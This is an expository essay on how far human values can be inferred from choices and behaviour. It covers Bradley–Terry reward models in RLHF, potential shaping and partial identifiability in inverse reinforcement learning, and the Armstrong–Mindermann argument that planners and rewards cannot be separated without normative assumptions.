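# What choices can and cannot reveal about human values, and which further signals help

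## What it means to identify values from choices

Economists have long inferred what people value from what they choose, and AI developers now do the same on a large scale. To train a chatbot, a developer shows people two answers to the same question, asks which is better, and collects many thousands of these judgments. A program learns to predict the judgments, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the program rates highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on choices carrying information about values. Choices do carry some, but quite different values can produce the same choices, and some of those differences would stay hidden no matter how many questions people answered.

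Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a test result and gets two draft answers. Answer A is frank and rather cold, while answer B is gentler and vaguer. The patient picks A. Perhaps the patient cares about both honesty and kindness, and A's extra honesty outweighs its coldness. Or perhaps the patient does not care about kindness at all. Suppose A gets 3 points for honesty and 1 for kindness, and B gets 1 for honesty and 2 for kindness. Someone who adds the points scores A at 4 and B at 3. Someone who counts honesty at half weight and ignores kindness scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. A leads by one point either way, so we cannot tell from the choice which set of values the patient holds.

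### From choices to scores

*Choice data* are records of what people did or picked. Some record behaviour, such as a driver's route through a city. Others record answers to *pairwise comparisons*, in which a person sees two options and says which is better. A comparison is a *forced choice* if the person must pick one. Researchers try to infer a *reward function* from these records, which is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. Economists call it a utility function.

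People are not perfectly consistent, so the standard model treats choice as a matter of probability. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which goes back to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and takes its name from Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The chance of picking one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

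P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A lead of zero gives 50%, one point gives 73%, and two points give 88%. To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded picks most likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that the model is usually built by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with a component that outputs a single number for each answer. The result, called a *scalar reward model*, does not show which values produced that number.

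The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. A person whose scores for three answers are 2, 1 and 0 picks the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the differences, and so none of these probabilities. Statisticians set the zero point by convention. Fang and colleagues list the two common conventions, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to set one option's score at zero. Neither convention tells us whether a person thinks the answers are good or bad, because a patient who finds all three excellent and a patient who finds all three dreadful can respond to every comparison alike.

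### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they predict exactly the same data, however much is collected. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, leave only one candidate. It is *partially identifiable* if they narrow the candidates but leave more than one. Bradley–Terry scores are a mild example, because without a convention for the constant, the remaining candidates are the true scores and every uniformly shifted copy of them. Narrowing the set this far requires a chain of comparisons between every pair of options. If people compare A only with B, and C only with D, each pair has its own free constant and the answers can't be used to compare A with C. Observed behaviour leaves a larger set because of *potential shaping*, which changes a reward function without changing optimal behaviour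 in a given environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish.

This vocabulary comes from econometrics. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, separates the question of identification, which assumes that the full distribution of the data is known, from the question of what a finite sample supports. Molinari recommends starting with what the data alone imply, then adding assumptions step by step and reporting how much each one shrinks the set. This order guards against the temptation, which the econometricians Koopmans and Reiersol described in 1950, to pick assumptions because they deliver a unique answer.

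The patient's two answers show the difference between the questions. If ten people compare A with B and six pick A, the true share could well be 40% or 80%. Asking ten thousand people reduces the uncertainty to about one percentage point. But more data can't determine the free constant, because no comparison depends on it.

A million more votes on A against B would not settle whether voters give any weight to kindness, but a new comparison would. Voters could choose between B and answer C, which has 1 point for honesty and 1 for kindness, making it as honest as B but less kind. The person who adds the points picks B 73% of the time, while the person who ignores kindness picks it half the time. A claim that even unlimited data will not help is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of data.

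Some ambiguities matter more than the constant, and no forced choice resolves them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that multiplying a person's scores and the noise in their answers by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may split 50–50 because two answers are about equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that takes effort to notice. Collecting more votes of the same kind does not distinguish these two cases.

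### What pooled comparisons fix

Most datasets pool answers from many people, and there is no particular reason to think that the pool follows the Bradley–Terry formula. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe what the comparisons encode without first assuming a model. They describe it as a table of win probabilities, which gives the chance that one answer beats another for each question and pair of answers that the data cover. The votes might come from people with stable scores, from two groups that disagree, or from an AI system. If the win probabilities match, the preference information is the same, and no analysis of votes that are not labelled by source can tell these cases apart.

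A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce only some of these tables. Ten options make 45 pairs, so the model has to match 45 win probabilities using only nine scores, after fixing the constant. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the model fits if, for each question, the winning and losing answers could have come from two independent draws, one from a pool of winners and one from a pool of losers. It may therefore not fit a dataset in which someone makes each winner by editing the loser.

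A rock-paper-scissors cycle is the textbook case where giving each option a single score fails. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. No scores can fit this pattern, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If each pair is compared equally often, fitting software still returns three scores, but they are all equal and so predict 50% for every pair.

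Pukdee and colleagues prove the general rule that the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose win probabilities are closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data. So when the model is false, the choice of which pairs to ask about partly determines the scores. Pukdee and colleagues checked the rule on synthetic data, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was true, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it was false, even though the scores were converging to the closest match.

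The closest fit to people's choices can rank the options in the wrong order. In an example from Xing, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. People pick A over B about 60% of the time and A over C about 60%, but they pick B over C about 88% of the time because the gap between B and C is much easier to notice. The majority is right in every comparison, yet a Bradley–Terry model fit to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first because B wins so often against C.

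Real votes depart slightly from what a single score per model would predict. Xing examined 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different language models. Circular patterns, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, made up 4.2% of the variation between pairs of models, compared with an average of 2.5% expected by chance. That is enough to reject any assignment of one score per model at the one percent level, though the result weakens if ties count as half a win. These patterns may also come from pooling visitors who disagree with each other. For predicting votes, the best single score is nearly as good as the whole table of pairwise results, losing only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. But we can't infer from this how many values the voters hold.

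### Several values, or one overall score

*Pluralism across people* means that different people hold different values or weigh them differently. *Internal pluralism* means that one person holds several values that can conflict. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. That person may find neither option better but also not regard them as equal.

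Either kind of pluralism can occur without the other, but pooled votes don't distinguish them. Suppose 60% of patients always pick the franker answer and 40% always pick the gentler one. The franker answer wins 60% of the time. It also wins 60% of the time if every patient is torn and picks it six times in ten. The two populations look identical in *anonymous data*, meaning comparisons pooled without a record of which choices came from the same person. Developers have tended to merge both kinds anyway. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and then, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes, collapsed their feedback into one reward signal.

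Whether researchers can recover several values separately, or only one overall score, depends partly on what they already know. The example of the patient gave the honesty and kindness points in advance, so a few well-chosen comparisons were enough to determine the weights. Usually researchers have to learn the points too, which makes the task harder. A's total of 4 could then be 3 for honesty and 1 for kindness, or 2 for each, and every comparison would come out the same.

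More elaborate models help only a little. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies a model in which each choice depends on several objectives. Under its assumptions, comparisons can identify two objectives but not which is which. With three or more, the objectives can be rotated into one another in infinitely many ways without changing any choice probability.

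Asking people to compare options on one value at a time helps identify their values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such comparisons, in which people judge, for example, which option is more honest and by how much. If each person's overall judgement is a weighted sum of the values, and chains of comparisons connect the options, researchers can learn a separate score for each value that represents those judgements correctly. This method requires someone to name the values beforehand.

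### Preferences as a stand-in for values

An older objection to inferring values from choices is that preferences are the wrong thing to recover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks two options and leaves out why. People construct their preferences from reasons and from richer notions such as honesty or health, so anyone who knows only the ranking will have trouble predicting how a person would judge something new. More flexible utility functions make this problem worse. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. One function that fits these purchases assigns apples a higher value than oranges. Another fits just as well by assigning a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases, but it is useless for predicting what the shopper will buy next time.

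The practice they criticise is common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and that 79% neither defined nor described what values are. The 82% figure is less surprising given that they drew their sample from papers citing four well-known works on training with human feedback, which relies on preference data. The 79% figure depends on judgement calls, and the annotators agreed on that question only about three-quarters of the time.

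One reason to use preferences anyway is that they are easy to collect. Liu and colleagues observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct example to copy. Another defence comes from welfare economics. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, grant that people's preferences are not always self-interested and that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Satisfying preferences is therefore not the same as well-being, but preferences can still be evidence of it. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, accepts that where preferences are poor evidence of what benefits people, there is little reason to satisfy them. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories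 of Welfare*, replies that the defence is incomplete until someone shows that preferences are reliable enough evidence. On a minority view, which *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* takes up, welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences.

These arguments concern well-being, but people also value other things, such as justice or the welfare of strangers, even when that leaves them worse off. Preferences can still be evidence of these values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold a similar view, accepting preferences as proxies for values and rejecting them only as the target of alignment. Whether this evidence is good enough depends on its use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful behaviour even though its reward is only partially identified, depends on how the answers were pooled, and extends no further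 than the comparisons in the data. That may be enough for a company that wants a chatbot people like, but finding out whether those people care about kindness will require stronger assumptions or a different kind of evidence.

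## Reward functions that the same behaviour cannot tell apart

Even if we could watch one person forever, and that person had a single reward function and planned well, we could not work out the reward function from their behaviour. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which first set out the problem formally, already treats this ambiguity as a key issue. For example, a reward function that gives zero to everything makes every course of action optimal, because none can earn more than another. It therefore fits any behaviour, so we learn nothing about the person from the fact that it fits theirs.

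Ruling out the zero function does not help much, because a reward function that gives one point to whatever the person does in each situation and zero to everything else fits just as well. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This narrows the choice, but the person may have only slightly preferred what they did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the related objection that such methods treat the observed behaviour as clearly the best, when real behaviour is noisy and sometimes falls short of the best.

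### Potential shaping

The best-understood ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Picture a person who moves between *states*, such as jobs or places to live. In state s the person takes action a, receives the reward r(s,a), and ends up in a new state s′, possibly with some luck involved. A person with a discount rate γ of 0.9 counts next year's reward at 90% of its face value, the following year's at 81%, and so on. Potential shaping gives each state a number h(s), which can be anything, and changes the reward to

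r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states that the action might lead to. The person receives a bonus for reaching a state and, one step later, pays a charge that exactly cancels it after discounting. Over a lifetime everything cancels except the charge for the starting state, which the person cannot avoid. Every plan gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is safe in every environment.

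The two rewards can describe very different people. Suppose a retiree decides each year whether to live in the city or by the sea the next year, and her discount rate is 0.9. The two hypotheses below about what she gets out of each year differ by potential shaping, with h = 20 by the sea and h = 0 in the city.

| This year | Sea-lover | Mover |
|---|---|---|
| In the city, decides to stay | 0 | 0 |
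| In the city, decides to move to the sea | 0 | 18 |
| By the sea, decides to stay | 1 | −1 |
| By the sea, decides to move back | 1 | −19 |

The sea-lover enjoys living by the sea. The mover dislikes every year there, but gets a great thrill from moving there and finds leaving very painful. When they live in the city, moving to the sea for good is worth 9 points to either of them, and waiting a year first is worth 8.1. Once by the sea, the sea-lover can expect 10 points from staying and 9.1 from leaving, while the mover can expect −10 and −10.9. Both therefore move to the sea and stay, even though the mover is miserable there.

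### What noisy choices reveal

If the retiree always makes the best choice, we learn which action is best but not by how much. We would learn more if her choices were somewhat noisy. Under a standard model called Boltzmann rationality, the chance of taking an action depends on its long-run value through the same kind of formula as in the Bradley–Terry model. A lead of 0.9 points means she picks the better action 71% of the time, so we can work out the lead from her choice frequencies. But the lead is 0.9 points in both places for both the sea-lover and the mover, so these frequencies can't tell us which one she is.

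This holds in general. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out for econometrics how much such choices identify, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave a corresponding theorem for machine learning. Suppose we know the environment, the discount rate and how noisy the person's choices are. Two reward functions then produce the same noisy behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping. With the noise scaled to one, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

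r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where π(a|s) is the chance that the person takes action a in state s, and v is any function of the state. Cao and colleagues show that v is the total value the person expects from that state onwards. So behaviour puts no limit at all on how good or bad a person expects life in a given state to be.

Counting makes the result less surprising. The retiree has two actions in each of two states, so her reward function consists of four numbers. Her behaviour gives us only two, the chance that she chooses the sea when she is in the city and the chance that she chooses it when she is already there. We can therefore choose one number freely for each state and still match her behaviour. With a hundred states, we could choose a hundred numbers freely.

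The two fields reached the same result because they use the same model. Economists attribute the noise in people's choices to passing influences on utility that they can't observe, while machine learning researchers assume that the person gets a bonus for behaving randomly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two accounts predict identical behaviour once their noise is on the same scale. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results like the one both fields reached from finite sets of states and actions to infinite ones, such as positions on a road.

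Setting v to zero gives an especially unhelpful solution, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses as a starting point. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the retiree, this means −0.34 points for choosing the sea and −1.24 for choosing the city, wherever she currently lives. This reward function fits her behaviour perfectly, but only because it restates it. Any behaviour that gives every action some chance can be fitted this way, however irrational its source, so a perfect fit in one environment is no evidence that the person plans in the way the model assumes.

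### Comparisons leave less open than demonstrations

We might do better by asking the retiree questions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares kinds of data by asking which changes to the reward function would leave unlimited data of each kind unchanged. One kind is strictly less ambiguous than another if it rules out every reward function the other does, and more. The table gives the paper's results for four kinds of data, from least to most ambiguous, ignoring rewards for things that can never happen.

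| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour, however short | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Shaping in which h is the same for every starting state |
| Noisily optimal behaviour | Any shaping, and how an action's reward is spread over its chance outcomes |
| Exactly optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

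The retiree's case shows why comparisons can reveal more than watching. If we ask her to compare two histories that both begin in the city, she will answer the same way whether she is the sea-lover or the mover. But we can also ask her to compare a life spent entirely by the sea with one spent entirely in the city. The sea-lover values these at 10 and 0, and the mover at −10 and 0, so they give opposite answers. Watching her can't reveal this difference, because people don't choose where they start.

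Comparisons of short stretches narrow down the reward function further. When choosing between one year of staying by the sea and one year of staying in the city, the sea-lover picks the sea 73% of the time and the mover picks it 27% of the time. In the setting that Skalse and colleagues study, people can also compare one step with an empty stretch in which nothing happens, an option that people who rate chatbot answers do not get. The empty stretch is worth zero, so these comparisons settle the constant that ordinary Bradley–Terry scores leave undetermined.

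These results depend heavily on the noise. A person who never made a mistake would reveal only how they order the histories, whereas their error rate shows how much more they value one history than another. Skalse and colleagues therefore rank noisy comparisons as less ambiguous than perfect ones, but they stress that this requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form and each pair to come up many times. Real data can't meet the second condition for questions about a person's whole life, because nobody can answer the same one a thousand times.

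### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity doesn't matter for some purposes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, while the environment and discount rate stay the same, every reward that fits a person's noisy behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two plans. An assistant choosing a home for the retiree would therefore make the same decisions with the sea-lover's rewards as with the mover's. Skalse and colleagues also find that most kinds of data are enough to compute optimal behaviour in the environment they came from. The exception is error-free comparisons when outcomes involve luck, because a ranking of outcomes alone can't show whether a gamble is worth taking.

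This ambiguity matters more if we want to understand the person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a program built to imitate someone can do well with the wrong reward, but one built to learn their preferences cannot. A friend of the retiree would want to know whether she was happy by the sea, even if the answer didn't change where she lived.

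The ambiguity also matters when circumstances change. Economists know this problem from the Lucas critique of 1976. People adjust their decisions when policy changes, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Suppose the retiree becomes more patient and her discount rate rises to 0.99. The sea-lover still moves to the sea, but the mover now stays in the city because the 18-point thrill no longer makes up for later losses worth 99 points.

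A change in the environment can also separate them. Suppose half of all moves to the sea now fail, and the mover gets her thrill from each attempt. The sea-lover will stay by the sea, but the mover will leave so that she can try moving there again. Each departure loses her 19 points, but she can now expect two thrills from it, worth 36 points in total before discounting.

Luck creates a further ambiguity if rewards depend on how an action turns out. If an operation succeeds half the time, a patient who values success at 10 points and failure at −4 expects 3 points on average, and so does a patient with those values reversed. At those odds, their choices about the operation look the same. If the success rate rises to 90%, the operation is worth 8.6 points to the first patient and −2.6 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the odds have changed, the average reward that a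 program has learned for an action could be anything. The result is this strong only because they let rewards depend on outcomes. Cao and colleagues attach rewards to states and actions alone, which removes this ambiguity by assumption.

Discounting creates another difficulty, because people do not seem to discount at a constant rate. Experiments suggest that they discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward t steps away a weight of roughly 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 before the person joins, so it looks worthwhile.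 After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

Skalse and Abate show that in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, we could not watch such a person and work out what they would do with a constant discount rate. For any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour in the hyperbolic discounter but different optimal behaviour at the constant rate. The only possible exception is a constant rate that matches the person's drop in weight over the first step, which is one half in the gym example.

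### What removes the ambiguity, and what it costs

One remedy is to observe behaviour under different conditions while the reward function stays the same. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. For the retiree, any two different discount rates would be enough. Behaviour at each rate is consistent with a different set of possible rewards, and the two sets share only the true reward and versions of it shifted by a constant.

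This works only if her values stay the same while her patience changes, or if we can find a second person with the same values and different patience. The difference in patience also has to be large. In her case, the calculation divides errors in the estimated log-odds by the gap between the two discount rates, so comparing 0.90 with 0.91 magnifies them a hundredfold. We also need to know the rates, but Abbring and Daljord (2020) note that choices alone do not reveal a person's discount rate, which is why researchers usually assume one. They also show that a popular remedy, assuming that some circumstance affects a person's prospects but not their immediate reward, does not in general identify a single rate.

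Changing the environment may be more practical, but some environments reveal more about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two small grids that contain the same two kinds of cell in different layouts. Unlimited feedback in one grid yields a reward that works in both, while unlimited feedback in the other is also consistent with rewards that fail in the first. Skalse and colleagues suggest that new environments may help more than new kinds of data, because most kinds leave similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that a learned reward can carry over to new environments without being fully identified, provided that the training environments' transition probabilities are linearly independent.

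A deadline can help distinguish reward functions, as a second environment can. Suppose the retiree is in the city and has one decision left, after which nothing counts. The sea-lover has no reason to prefer either option, while the mover will choose the one that gives her 18 points. Cao and colleagues show that watching people up to a known end point can identify the reward up to a constant, if their actions lead to sufficiently varied futures. This requires rewards that do not change over time and a known value for whatever comes at the end. It also requires many repetitions, which are not available here because people retire only once.

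We can also restrict the form of the reward. If we assume that the retiree cares only about where she lives, and not about moving, we can rule out the mover. A method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains one program to imitate a person and another to spot the imitation, relies on this assumption. Kang shows that it also needs actions whose outcomes don't depend on chance, states that are well connected and well covered by the data, and training that reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. Even if they all hold, the assumption is a poor fit for human values, because it rules out objecting to a lie that would lead to the same outcome as the truth.

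Econometricians usually prefer an *anchor action*, an action whose reward they assume they know in every state. In the economist John Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. Kang explains that how often the person picks each action relative to the anchor gives the difference in long-run value between the two. The anchor's known reward then lets econometricians solve for the total value of each state. Subtracting the value of the future from the value of each action gives its immediate reward, with no unknown constant.

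The anchor still lets the model fit any pattern of choices, so Kang calls it a normalisation rather than a restriction. But a wrong anchor fits the choices just as well as a right one. Suppose the retiree is really the sea-lover, and her last year by the sea is worth 1 point even if she decides to leave. A researcher who assumes that choosing the city is worth zero wherever she lives would conclude that choosing the sea is worth 0.9 points, and would predict her current behaviour perfectly. But if half of all moves began to fall through, the researcher would expect her to stay by the sea 71% of the time, when the true figure would be 84%.

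Anchors also need an action that people take often enough to measure, and many situations have no natural candidate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* instead fixes the average reward in each state, which a researcher could estimate from separate records of outcomes, such as the results of standard medical care. In an experiment with 20 actions, adding such records recovered the reward better than anchor methods that used behaviour alone. This requires a second dataset that measures rewards directly, and such data is easier to collect for blood pressure than for honesty.

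The last remedy is to prefer simple rewards. Ng and Russell added a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* recounts. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to rewards that change over time, looking for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each period for as long as one fixed reward can explain the behaviour before starting another. They prove that it finds the minimum number of changes, though the person's reward may have changed more often than that.

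Choosing the simplest reward function does not always leave just one. Shehab and colleagues mention someone who moves from A to B, either because they like B or because they dislike A. Similarly, the retiree might gain a point for each year by the sea or lose a point for each year in the city. These rewards lead to the same behaviour because they differ only by a constant, and they are equally simple because each is zero in one place and nonzero in the other.

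Researchers can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as how honest and how kind an action is. Under this assumption, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so ten times the data cuts it to about a tenth. This holds even if the demonstrations cover some states more than others. However, their measure of error ignores differences in the weights that have no effect on behaviour. If every action open to a person were as kind as it was honest, researchers could quickly learn the combined weight of honesty and kindness from demonstrations, but never how to divide it between them.

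## Telling values apart from mistakes and false beliefs

Watching someone in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity about their reward function, but only if we know how they turn rewards into actions. The standard models assume that people choose well, apart from random noise. But people procrastinate, misjudge odds and forget things, so their behaviour reflects these failings as well as their values. If we know nothing about those failings, any reward function is consistent with a person's behaviour.

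### Any reward fits if the planner can be anything

A woman puts out her running shoes and sets an alarm for six every evening, but each morning she turns it off and goes back to sleep. Most of us would say that she wants to run but gives in to sleepiness. This explanation has two parts, what she wants and how she acts on it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the second part a *planner*, the possibly flawed process that turns a reward function into behaviour.

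The argument assumes that behaviour is the output of a planner applied to a reward function. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the behaviour, meaning what the person would do in every situation. We can observe π, but not p or R.

The trouble is that many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward to the behaviour, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward is.

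The table gives the sensible explanation of the runner's behaviour, followed by three strange ones that fit it equally well.

| Planner | Reward function | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well, but gives in to sleepiness | Points for running | Get her out of bed |
| Always takes the action with the most points | 1 point for setting the alarm and 1 for going back to sleep | Leave her alone |
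| Always takes the action with the fewest points | −1 point for setting the alarm and −1 for going back to sleep | Stop her from doing either |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed routine | 0 points for everything | Anything, since nothing matters to her |

She never makes a mistake if she has the perfect planner in the second row, and everything she does is a mistake if she has the contrary planner in the third. We can also reverse both parts of the sensible explanation, so that she hates running and her planner works against whatever she values. The reversals cancel out, and she behaves exactly as before.

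Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know what the runner would do in every situation, so more observation would not help. This makes the problem worse than potential shaping, which a change of environment can expose. The problem also makes it hard to act on her behalf. Suppose the worst plan an assistant could follow would leave someone 100 points worse off than the best plan. Then whatever plan the assistant follows for the runner, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes that plan at least 50 points worse than the best one.

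### Why the simplest explanation may not be the right one

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to data points, since infinitely many curves will fit. They usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the strange explanations of the runner, even though those explanations look contrived.

They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits the runner gives her behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The strange pairs are hardly more complex than that description, which puts them among the simplest that fit, give or take a small constant. For the planner that ignores its reward, we write down her behaviour and add a reward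 of zero. For the perfect planner, we write down her behaviour, give a point for following it, and add an instruction to take the action with the most points. Reversing the sensible pair adds only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

This does not yet show that the strange pairs are simpler than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that they are and argue for it informally. The sensible pair must specify the size of each of a person's biases in each situation. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers (the last digits of people's social security numbers) changed how much they would pay for goods, and the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of behaviour includes what people paid, but not how much of that was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years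 without finding a simple rule that separates values from mistakes.

A lot depends on this conjecture. Statisticians who turn simplicity into probability usually halve an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its program. If the sensible pair were the simplest of all and the perfect-planner pair were 20 bits longer, we would favour the sensible pair by about a million to one. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss this way, because an instruction to find the highest number is about as long as one to find the lowest.

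The result also depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols to write, which would make the sensible pair the simplest by far. Switching between two languages changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their theorem only for "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which steps such as reversing a sign or finding the highest number need only short programs. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, though researchers haven't agreed on a definition of "reasonable".

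Building human psychology into a language for describing people could work, but the language's designer would first have to decide which human actions are mistakes.

Other measures of simplicity don't make the argument work either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the fixed routine among the simplest explanations. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the fixed routine, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the perfect planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three strange pairs, but it could still allow a combination that uses the fixed routine in some situations and the perfect planner in the rest.

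### The same problem with beliefs

Even someone who plans perfectly may be acting on false beliefs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens, one of his 990 possible hands, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the tens.

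Economists usually assume that people choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose folding is worth zero to Alice. The table shows three versions of her that find calling equally attractive.

| Alice | Her estimate of her chance of winning | Value of winning | Value of losing | Expected utility of calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
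| Wants money and trusts the odds | 90% | 1 | −1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Wants Bob to win and trusts his confidence | 10% | −1 | 1 | −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 |
| Cares more about winning but is less sure | 60% | 2 | −1 | 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 |

If Alice's choices are noisy in the standard way, all three versions of her call 69% of the time. Raising the stakes doesn't tell them apart, because doubling every value doubles the expected utility for each. But if Alice saw Bob's cards and knew she would win, calling would be worth 1 or 2 points to the versions that want to win and −1 to the version that wants to lose.

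We might therefore learn people's utilities by offering them gambles with known probabilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, shows that unlimited data from such gambles would identify the utilities. When people choose under uncertainty, their beliefs and utilities affect the choice only through expected utility, so a change in one can largely make up for a change in the other. Gambles with stated probabilities avoid this problem because they don't involve such beliefs. But in Helzner's simulations, including these gambles narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1% when the total number of choices stayed the same. Helzner did not select the gambles to be as informative as possible, so better ones might narrow it further.

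In everyday life, we would work out whether Alice wants Bob or money by watching how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or by listening to what she tells her friends. In a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong agrees but argues that this relies on assumptions about what people are like. We can imagine an Alice who wants Bob but acts in every situation exactly as someone who wants money would. She would be very strange, but we couldn't rule out this possibility from anything she did.

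### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann propose that we stop relying only on behaviour and simplicity. They would add *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot establish. For example, we might assume that people are more likely to act against their values when they are drunk. People seem to make assumptions like this all the time. We often agree about what someone else wants, and since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to computers, we must be relying on more than that person's behaviour.

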